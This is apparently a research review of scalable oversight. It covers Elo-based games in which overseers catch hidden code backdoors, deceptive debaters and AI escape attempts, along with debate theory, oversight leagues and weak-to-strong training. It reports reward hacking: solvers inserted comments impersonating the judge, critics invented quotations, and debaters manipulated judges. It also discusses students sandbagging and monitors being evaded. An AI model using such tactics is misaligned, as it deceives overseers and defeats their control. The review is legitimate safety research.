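Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The scores showed all three stages, though some models with low general scores were far from the curve. The researchers note in their summary that the best models scored consistently higher going first than going second. The rules favor the first player, so a role score reflects the rules as well as the player's skill.

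The counting game supports the three-stage shape in games where perfect play is simple and known, but it is weaker evidence about oversight, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like or whether today's models are near a plateau. For the oversight games, the researchers compared a straight line with versions that had a plateau at one or both ends, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Each fit used only 13 or 14 models, so it could not have detected a plateau just beyond the best model.

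### Four games with different slopes

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers looking for one hidden enemy. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, the system tries to hide a flaw in a working program, and the overseer reviews the result. In Wargames, a fictional AI company's monitor tries to keep the company's main AI from escaping, while a narrator decides what happens over five simulated months.

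| Game | Overseer's score as general score rises | System's score as general score rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | rises | rises more slowly |
| **Debate** | rises | stays flat |
| **Backdoor Code** | rises slightly | rises steeply |
| **Wargames** | rises | stays roughly flat |

In three of the games, general ability helps the overseer more than the system. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' line to be flat because the two argue against each other. The Debate pattern in the table comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, the judges' scores were mostly flat too. The experiment used only 20 questions from each set.

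Backdoor Code looks worst for oversight because more capable systems were better at producing flaws that worked. Once a system had produced a working flaw, its general score made no difference to whether the overseer noticed. The steep slope therefore measures programming skill more than deception, and it can't continue indefinitely, since no system can produce a working flaw more than 100% of the time.

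The Backdoor Code scores also don't count false alarms, so an overseer could get a perfect score by flagging every program. Each verdict is a majority vote over five reviews by the same model, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

The Wargames result is the least certain of the four. The paper describes the systems' scores as mostly constant, but the researchers' summary says they rise slowly and fit the line much less well than the overseers' scores do. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also a contestant. Goel and colleagues found that language models favour answers from models like themselves, so the narrator may have favoured contestants similar to it. The systems used much the same strategies whatever their general score. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be why the more capable ones did not escape more often.

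### Do the role scores fit the matches?

Engels and colleagues report no test of whether two scores per model can explain the win matrix. They resampled the results 200 times to put confidence intervals on the scores, but these intervals account only for chance in the match results. They also compared straight lines with plateaus to test how role scores depend on general scores, taking the role scores as given.

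The researchers publish the win rates for every pair, so others could use their data for a test. With 14 models, a full table has 196 results, and the role scores account for 27 independent numbers. That leaves 169 independent two-by-two checks per game, far more than in most match records used to look for cycles.

The number of games limits what the checks could detect. Wargames had 50 games per match-up. If all four match-ups in a two-by-two block are close to even, the standard error of the block's sum is about 98 Elo points, so a departure from additivity would need to be about 275 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The two specialised overseers in the earlier example, who each catch one system 90% of the time and the other 20%, depart from additivity by about 1,245 points. One block would be enough to detect them, but detecting milder specialists would require combining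 many blocks.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point difference between two models from their win rate alone takes 356 games. Its own experiment averaged only about 66 games per pairing, so it pooled all 1,855 games across 28 pairings to get precise scores. Engels and colleagues pool in the same way, so each Wargames role score draws on 650 games. Pooling gives a precise average for each model, but it doesn't improve the estimate for a particular match-up unless the models' scores account for the results of individual pairings.

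In Backdoor Code, there is a reason to expect a misfit even if no overseer specialises. The system has to pass two hurdles, producing a working flaw and then escaping notice, so its chance of winning is one probability multiplied by another. Suppose system 1 produces a working flaw in 90% of attempts and system 2 in 30%. Overseer A misses 80% of working flaws and overseer B misses 20%. The overseers' win rates are then:

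| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer A** | 28% | 76% |
| **Overseer B** | 82% | 94% |

B does better than A against both systems, so the ranking of the two overseers is consistent. But facing system 1 instead of system 2 divides A's odds by about 8 and B's by only about 3.4. Additive scores would require the same factor for both. Scores fitted to weak overseers would therefore exaggerate how much a system gains against a strong overseer by being a better programmer. Even if system 1 always produced a working flaw, it would get past B only 20% of the time.

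### The formula for a chain

In nested oversight, each checked model becomes the overseer of a stronger one. Let $D$ be the general gap between the first overseer and the last system, and let $R$ be the role gap, which is the last system's score for evading minus the first overseer's score for catching. A chain of $n$ steps divides $D$ into equal parts. If $m_o$ and $m_s$ are the slopes for overseers and systems, and the first overseer's role score is zero, the scores at step $k$ are

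$$o_k=(k-1)\,\frac{m_oD}{n}\qquad\qquad s_k=R-m_sD+k\,\frac{m_sD}{n}$$

The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its probability of success is the product

$$P_n=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_k-o_k)/400}}$$

When both slopes are 1, the difference between the two scores is the same at every step, and the product becomes

$$P_n=\left(1+10^{(R-D+D/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If the general gap is 1,200 points and the role gap is zero, the first overseer and the last system are evenly matched, so a single step succeeds half the time. With three steps, each overseer faces a system only 400 general points above it and leads by 800 role points, which gives odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. All three steps succeed 97% of the time.

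| Steps | Overseer's lead in each link | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 50% |
| **2** | 600 | 94% |
| **3** | 800 | 97% |
| **7** | 1,029 | 98% |
| **20** | 1,140 | 97% |

Adding steps makes each one safer but also means more steps can fail. Seven steps is the best number here. Engels and colleagues show that in games that are very hard for the system, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of general gap.

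The example favours the overseer, which leads by 1,200 points when the two general scores are equal. The chain works by staying close to equal general scores. If the role gap is still zero but the general gap is only 600 points, the best chain succeeds 75% of the time. Engels and colleagues call it counterintuitive that a wider general gap makes the problem easier. This happens because the role gap is fixed, so when the general gap widens, systems near the first overseer's general level are worse at evading it.

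When the game favours the system, a chain of steps is less likely to succeed than a single step. Suppose the overseer and system are evenly matched when their general scores are equal, so $R=D$, and let $x=10^{D/(400n)}$. One step then succeeds with probability $1/(1+x^n)$ and $n$ steps with probability $1/(1+x)^n$. Expanding $(1+x)^n$ gives $1+x^n$ plus other positive terms, so the chain is always worse. At a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%. The same argument holds when the system is further ahead.

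### Estimates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines from their four games into the formula and chose the best number of steps, up to 20. For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is about what random guessing would achieve, so in practice it is hardly better than the others. In the other games, the estimates are close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but at larger gaps the systems are so far ahead that a single step is best again.

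All four figures depend on extrapolation, since the models span only 274 points and at least one end of a 400-point gap must lie outside that range. The researchers also assumed that no role score reaches a plateau. This assumption matters a great deal for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest systems barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers in the matches. The estimated 10% success rate for the overseer depends on the systems' scores continuing to rise, but the rise comes from their skill at producing working flaws, which has a ceiling. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for the current game, though future systems might also learn to hide their flaws better.

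The success rate for a 400-point gap can vary even within a single game. When the two slopes differ, the role gap between two models depends on their positions on the general scale as well as the distance between them. In Mafia, for example, moving the whole chain up the scale helps the overseers because their scores rise faster.

Engels and colleagues also consider a lab that has to repeat the process. If each repetition succeeds with probability $P$, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after $\log(1/2)/\log P$ repetitions, which is about 23 for the three-step example. At any of the four estimated rates, a failure is likely by the second attempt.

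### One match-up that goes worse than predicted

A chain can work even if its first overseer would always lose to its last system. In the three-step example, those two never meet. A win matrix can therefore contain many upsets without harming a particular chain, as long as the upsets are in match-ups that the chain does not use.

Intransitivity harms a chain when it affects one of the links. If the overseer does 800 points worse in one of the three match-ups than the scores predict, it loses its lead and that link holds only half the time. The chain's success then falls from 97% to 49%, which is slightly worse than having no chain at all.

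| One link's shortfall, in Elo points | That link holds | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99% | 97% |
| **200** | 97% | 95% |
| **400** | 91% | 89% |
| **800** | 50% | 49% |
| **1,200** | 9% | 9% |

The chain tolerates modest errors because its links have large margins. In the cycle among Go programs, AlphaGo's policy version did about 210 points worse against the value version than the Elo ratings implied, and an error of that size would worsen this chain's result by only about two percentage points. The error was much larger for KataGo. Ratings based on games against amateurs would have made it an overwhelming favourite over the attacker trained to beat it, but it lost 97% of the time, a shortfall of well over 800 points. Whether a chain still works despite intransitivity depends largely on whether its systems resemble ordinary opponents or specialists like KataGo's attacker.

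Errors in the overseer's favour do not make up for errors against it, because a link that holds 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point but can lose up to 99. If each link in the example were equally likely to turn out 400 points better or worse than predicted, the chain's average success would fall from 97% to 87%.

Unpredictable links also change the best length for a chain. Suppose each link has a 2% chance of containing a blind spot that makes the overseer always lose. The seven-step chain then succeeds 85% of the time and the three-step chain 91%, which makes three steps the best choice. A designer who relied only on the ratings would have chosen seven steps over three for a predicted gain of one percentage point.

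A lab needs role scores to predict links that nobody has tested. In advance, that means nearly all of them, because most of the models do not exist yet. If the lab could measure every link directly, it could multiply the measured rates instead. Results from the links cannot be used to check the scores, because no two links have a score in common. A check requires extra matches that the chain doesn't use, such as the second overseer against the third system.

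Those extra match-ups can also serve as a backup. Suppose the link that fell to 50% is the third. If the first two overseers also check the last system, their scores predict that the first catches it 50% of the time and the second 91%. If the three overseers' mistakes are independent, at least one of them catches it 98% of the time, and the chain recovers to 96%. However, the backup produces more false alarms, and it is much less useful if all three models miss the same things.

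### How far to trust the model

There is a good case for using this model as a first approximation. Unlike general ratings, it separates catching from evading, and the results in Backdoor Code and Debate show how much the two can differ. It also needs little data, and Tang and colleagues found that simple ratings often predict best when data are scarce. Finally, it leads to practical advice. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods that favour the overseer when it and the system are equally able, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system.

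Additivity may be a fair description of the models Engels and colleagues tested. These were general-purpose models that had been instructed, but not trained, to deceive, and their strategies in Wargames were similar, so the group probably contains few specialists. The researchers would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but they could not fine-tune many of the 14 because those models were proprietary. The Go experiments suggest that this kind of training produces large departures from the ratings.

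The researchers also acknowledge that their backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and that role-playing an escape is quite different from carrying one out. They add that other versions of Mafia might produce different slopes, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of opposing each other.

The experiments also tested only single steps, whereas the steps in a real chain may depend on each other. Dependence by itself is a small problem when the links are reliable. If three links each hold 99% of the time, the chain holds between 97% and 99% of the time, however their failures are related. A more serious problem is that the overseer at step two was the suspect at step one. The formula treats it as fully loyal once the first overseer has won, but catching a model deceiving does not make it trustworthy. Someone still has to correct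 the model and confirm that the correction worked, and none of the four games measures that.

### Measurements with newer models

Later researchers often cite the study for the general rule that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does. The rule is accurate for the estimates as a whole, but the gap alone predicts little, because success rates at the same gap range from 9% to 52% across four games. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between unequal models, cites the more useful detail that some games favour the overseer and others the system.

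More capable systems are not always harder to oversee. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment with Llama 3 models under a lie detector that caught 99% of lies. Undetected deception fell from 34% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in the one with 405 billion. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, so it might not hold under a weaker overseer.

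Current models still score quite differently in different games, and how long a model thinks can matter as much as which model it is. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at chess, among other games. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 145 points above Claude Fable 5.2, enough to predict a 70% score against it, and cost a little over half as much per move while producing about five times as much text. A role score therefore applies to a model with a particular budget, and an overseer that has to give quick verdicts may perform worse than a score earned with more time would suggest.

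A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to how well it plays games with hidden roles. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* chose GPT-5-mini as the fixed opponent for measuring other models because it seemed a sensible player one tier below the best. GPT-5-mini appeared to understand the rules but failed to make very simple inferences. Scoring every model against one opponent is cheaper than fitting Elo ratings, but a model could score well by exploiting that opponent's particular mistakes.

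Other researchers skip ratings and measure the overseer they intend to use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tests models as guards that either allow an AI agent's action or refer it to a person. Claude Sonnet had an error score of 0.351 and the smaller Claude Haiku 0.373. Haiku's score varied by only a few thousandths between runs, but people disagreed enough about which actions were dangerous that the gap between the models may not mean much. The paper concludes that a guard's quality depends on the model, the threshold for raising an alarm and the mix of attacks, so a result applies only to the configuration tested.

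*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes a step further and lets the user choose an acceptable rate of misaligned behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 worked on software tasks while the weaker GPT-5.4-mini oversaw it:

| Target rate | One overseer | Two overseers |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| **10%** | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| **15%** | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| **20%** | 21.4% | 20.7% |

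The actual rate of misaligned behaviour stayed within about two percentage points of the target, without any estimate of how much stronger GPT-5.4 was than its overseer. At the strictest target, though, two points is a large error, since one overseer let through over 40% more misaligned behaviour than the user had allowed. These figures come from one system on one set of tasks, and a lab that replaced GPT-5.4 with a stronger model would have to measure them again.

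## Debate, leagues and training by weaker supervisors

Engels and colleagues put every overseer and system on a common scale. Other plans require less. In debate, two equally capable systems argue in front of a weaker judge. In an oversight league, an evaluator and an agent train against each other, and the evaluator has to stay ahead of the agent. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Cycles threaten the first two plans in different ways and hardly matter for the third, unless the strong model starts to exploit its supervisor.

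### Debate and optimal play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two systems by self-play to argue before a human judge. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a point simple enough to settle, rather than compare every possible holiday.

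The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium.

They support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Let $H$ be a judge that can only do quick checks. The first debater can win a debate about question $q$ exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

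The first debater can win if it has an opening statement that it can follow with another, whatever the reply, and so on until the judge agrees. With enough turns, optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

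This argument doesn't depend on how the judge's ability compares with that of the debaters, who may be far more capable. A debater with a winning strategy also beats every opponent, so it can't be part of a cycle. But all of this assumes perfect play, and real debaters have to learn their strategies.

The experiment in the 2018 paper avoided that difficulty. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from a debate. The debaters chose their pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the result is evidence about near-optimal play, not about whether training would produce it.

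### How training could lose honesty

Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that worried them. Both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying again and wins. Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose a proposer answers a question and a critic may or may not check the answer. The proposer's chances of winning are:

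| | Critic checks | Critic does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest proposer** | 50% | 50% |
| **Lying proposer** | 10% | 80% |

The proposer gains nothing by lying as long as the critic checks at least three answers in seven. Honesty with a careful critic is an equilibrium here, unlike any fixed choice in rock, paper, scissors. But against a proposer that is always honest, checking doesn't affect the critic's results, so training stops rewarding it and the critic can lose the skill. Keeping some old, lying proposers as opponents would maintain the reward for checking, because the critic wins 70 percentage points more often against a liar if it checks.

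Now suppose an honest proposer beats a checking critic 60% of the time, because the critic uses up its words looking for a flaw that isn't there. The critic then does better by not checking an honest proposer, and the proposer does better by lying to a critic that doesn't check. At the only equilibrium, the proposer lies one time in eight. Training against old opponents can't fix this, because the rules themselves reward some lying.

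Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play. They suggested training against a pool of past opponents as a partial remedy, and noted that the first AlphaGo used such a pool, though later versions worked without one.

### Tournaments between debaters

The first large experiments with language models measured debaters by how often they won. In 2024, Khan and colleagues compared 23 debaters built from models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The debaters argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Each debater received an Elo rating from a tournament against the others, then debated a copy of itself while the researchers recorded how often the judge found the right answer. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, apparently because persuasive models gained more from arguing for the right answer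 than for the wrong one.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters instead of only prompting them, and measured their skill by win rate against other training checkpoints. Again, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

Cycles among debaters would distort the ratings but weaken this conclusion only a little, because the researchers measured the judge's accuracy with each debater directly. The judge lacked information rather than ability, which is a more serious limitation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, with weak models judging strong ones. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate did not help on closed-book tests, where there was no hidden text to quote.

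### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Flash Lite, determined the reward by judging whether each answer was correct without seeing an answer key. Flash Lite stayed fixed during training. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and gained whatever reward the solver lost.

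| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge, after reading a critique** | 74.7% |
| **Answer key** | 77.3% |

The two-point gain matters less than the critic's effect on accuracy after the peak. Accuracy held up with a critic, but with the judge alone it fell as the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Those comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

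The researchers also looked for cycles by matching each version of the solver and critic against opponents from earlier and later in training (5% of the total in each direction). At first, later versions of both sides did better. This pattern faded after about 40% of training, and they report no clear cycling.

This test compares neighbouring versions, so it can miss a cycle, as it would in the disc game. The solver's rising accuracy on problems with known answers is better evidence of progress, because cycling would not produce it. There was no comparable outside measure of the critic's progress in debate. A harder test would be to train a new critic from scratch against the final solver, as Tseng and colleagues did with their Go attackers.

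The solver's mistakes may also have kept the critic good at finding errors. Even at its peak, the solver got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so the critic always had real errors to find. Training against a system that erred once in a thousand answers would do much less to maintain that skill.

Instead of training the debaters, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, had them produce many candidate statements and keep those most likely to win, which takes less compute. Adding a critic made the proposer's answers more accurate, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. The benefit may therefore come mostly from having any competent critic, rather than from a long contest between the two sides.

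### The judge as a fixed target

A debater can win without being better at finding the truth if it finds something the judge always believes. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A word limit stopped this, but they think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

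Human judges can be swayed too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or a subtle fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whichever suspect that side accused. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one of six language models, so an average manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. Trained debaters would presumably both learn such tricks, and the effects might partly cancel.

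Judges may also start with an opinion about the system. Recchia and colleagues gave people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

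A judge's general strength poorly predicts whether debate will help it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments. As judges, they used less capable models, chosen using leaderboards, and people without relevant expertise.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
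|---|---|---|
| **People** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The researchers estimated that the gap between debaters and judge was largest for people and for small open models such as Gemma, yet people improved and Gemma got much worse. The comparison is rough because the study deliberately balanced people with true and false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy. Sonnet's decline could also be due to chance. Even so, a lab could not have predicted these results from the size of the gap.

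Comparing one particular skill seems more useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate between models not specially trained to debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When equal debaters are not enough

Even with a reliable judge and two evenly matched debaters, the honest side can lose. In longer debates, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. Suppose Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

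*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points for being right. If one of ten ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, Bob can give the claim about each range a 10% chance of being false, and Alice has no reliable way to earn points. If Alice repeats the ten-way split in the next round, the typical error shrinks to 1%.

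Alice must also be able to win when she is honest, so her argument must still hold when Bob is slightly wrong about many claims at once. The paper calls an argument $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each smaller claim is misjudged with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it is stable with $\rho=4$.

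For a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, the main theorem has two parts. On nearly all questions for which Alice knows a stable argument, an honest Alice expects a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however capable. And for every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits Alice's expected payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

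The first part means that no opponent can counter an honest Alice with a stable argument, so her strategy cannot be part of a cycle. The second part depends on Bob adapting last, because the proof constructs a Bob for one fixed Alice. Training therefore has to approach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds. If both sides learn at once and Bob falls behind, a dishonest Alice can win until Bob catches up.

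The guarantee can also be hard to use in practice. The bound on Bob's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a split, and with ten claims that factor alone is about a billion. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/256, which is a weak signal to learn from. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability to fix an error in the original theorem.

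Early training results are discouraging. Researchers training language models in this game with reinforcement learning reported in 2026 that two of the theory's assumptions systematically failed. The models did not find near-best responses, and the learning signal did not faithfully reflect the incentives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of gap as a separate problem. Its case for safety needs guarantees that training explores enough strategies, as well as good human judgement and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

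### What a lead means in an oversight league

Debate usually leaves the judge unchanged, but the oversight league, a 2022 proposal, trains the overseer as well. An agent learns to score highly with an evaluator while the evaluator learns to recognise the agent's tricks. As in AlphaStar's league, each side practises against the other's latest version and a mix of older ones. To stay ahead of the agent, the evaluator also trains on artificial inputs designed to fool it and against simulated future versions of the agent.

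The proposal explicitly assumes that capability can be ranked on a single scale, and it defines the evaluator's capability as its ability to avoid being gamed. It also assumes that even a small lead for the agent would be catastrophic. If skill is cyclic, these assumptions conflict. Suppose the evaluator can only switch between the two specialised overseers, and the agent between the two systems they check. If each side keeps countering the other's latest version, the catch rate alternates between 90% and 20%. Whichever side changed last has the lead, and a single period at 20% may be enough for a catastrophe.

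Keeping old opponents helps if one evaluator can learn both skills, because it then catches both agents 90% of the time and the cycle ends. If it can't learn both, it can do no better than the 55% that switching at random guarantees. In either case, keeping old opponents only protects against the strategies those opponents used. The last Go program in Tseng and colleagues' arms race usually beat every earlier attacker but still lost to a new one.

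"Lead" would be clearer if it accounted for how the agent adapts to the evaluator. A lab could say that an evaluator leads by a certain training budget if no agent can push its catch rate below, say, 90% by training against it within that budget. The lab would then have to update the evaluator before the agent used up the budget. Having the evaluator practise against simulated future agents is a step toward this kind of lead.

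An evaluator that rejects everything can't be gamed, so an evaluator is ahead of the agent only if it also accepts good work. It can't learn this from competition with the agent alone, because the agent's failed tricks are examples of bad work, and many different standards would reject all of them. The evaluator needs some outside source of truth. In one recent training scheme, a critic names the claim it rates most likely to be wrong, and a separate checker determines whether it is.

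A large lead can even be useless. *TraceForge* (2026) describes training a generator to write reasoning that a critic could not tell from genuine examples. A critic smaller than the generator soon scored well on unseen examples, but it had learned shortcuts, and the generator learned nothing from it. The researchers switched to a critic at least as large as the generator and stopped its initial training once it could tell the two kinds of text apart by a modest margin.

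### Weak labels and strategic students

In weak-to-strong generalisation, "strong" means scoring higher on questions with known answers. Scores on a single test can't form a cycle, and the student has no opponent. In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak and strong models on language tasks. The weak model wrote its labels before the student began training on them, so the student could not influence them.

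In a more recent experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker model also trained a stronger one, and the 2023 measure can be applied to the results. Flash Lite, the weaker model, solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and training the student with the answer key gave a ceiling of 77.3%. At its peak, the student trained by the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap between these scores, and the student trained with a critic recovered 76%. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2023, because Flash Lite marked the student's answers instead of supplying its own. The researchers also needed the answer key to identify the peak.

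The difference between marking and labelling matters because a student trained on marks for its own answers can search for ones that the supervisor wrongly accepts, as the student without a critic did. The judge never changed, so this was not a cycle. A cycle could start if a lab corrected the judge after each exploit and later corrections undid earlier ones, so that old exploits worked again.

A student could also act strategically without exploiting any mark. If it could recognise questions with known answers, it might answer those well and copy its supervisor's mistakes on the rest. The recovered share would then be high without measuring performance on the questions where people most need help. Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. Accuracy peaked at about the level reached under the normal prompt, both with and without a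 critic, and the peak was again higher with one. They call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on a model that learned to mislead during earlier training.
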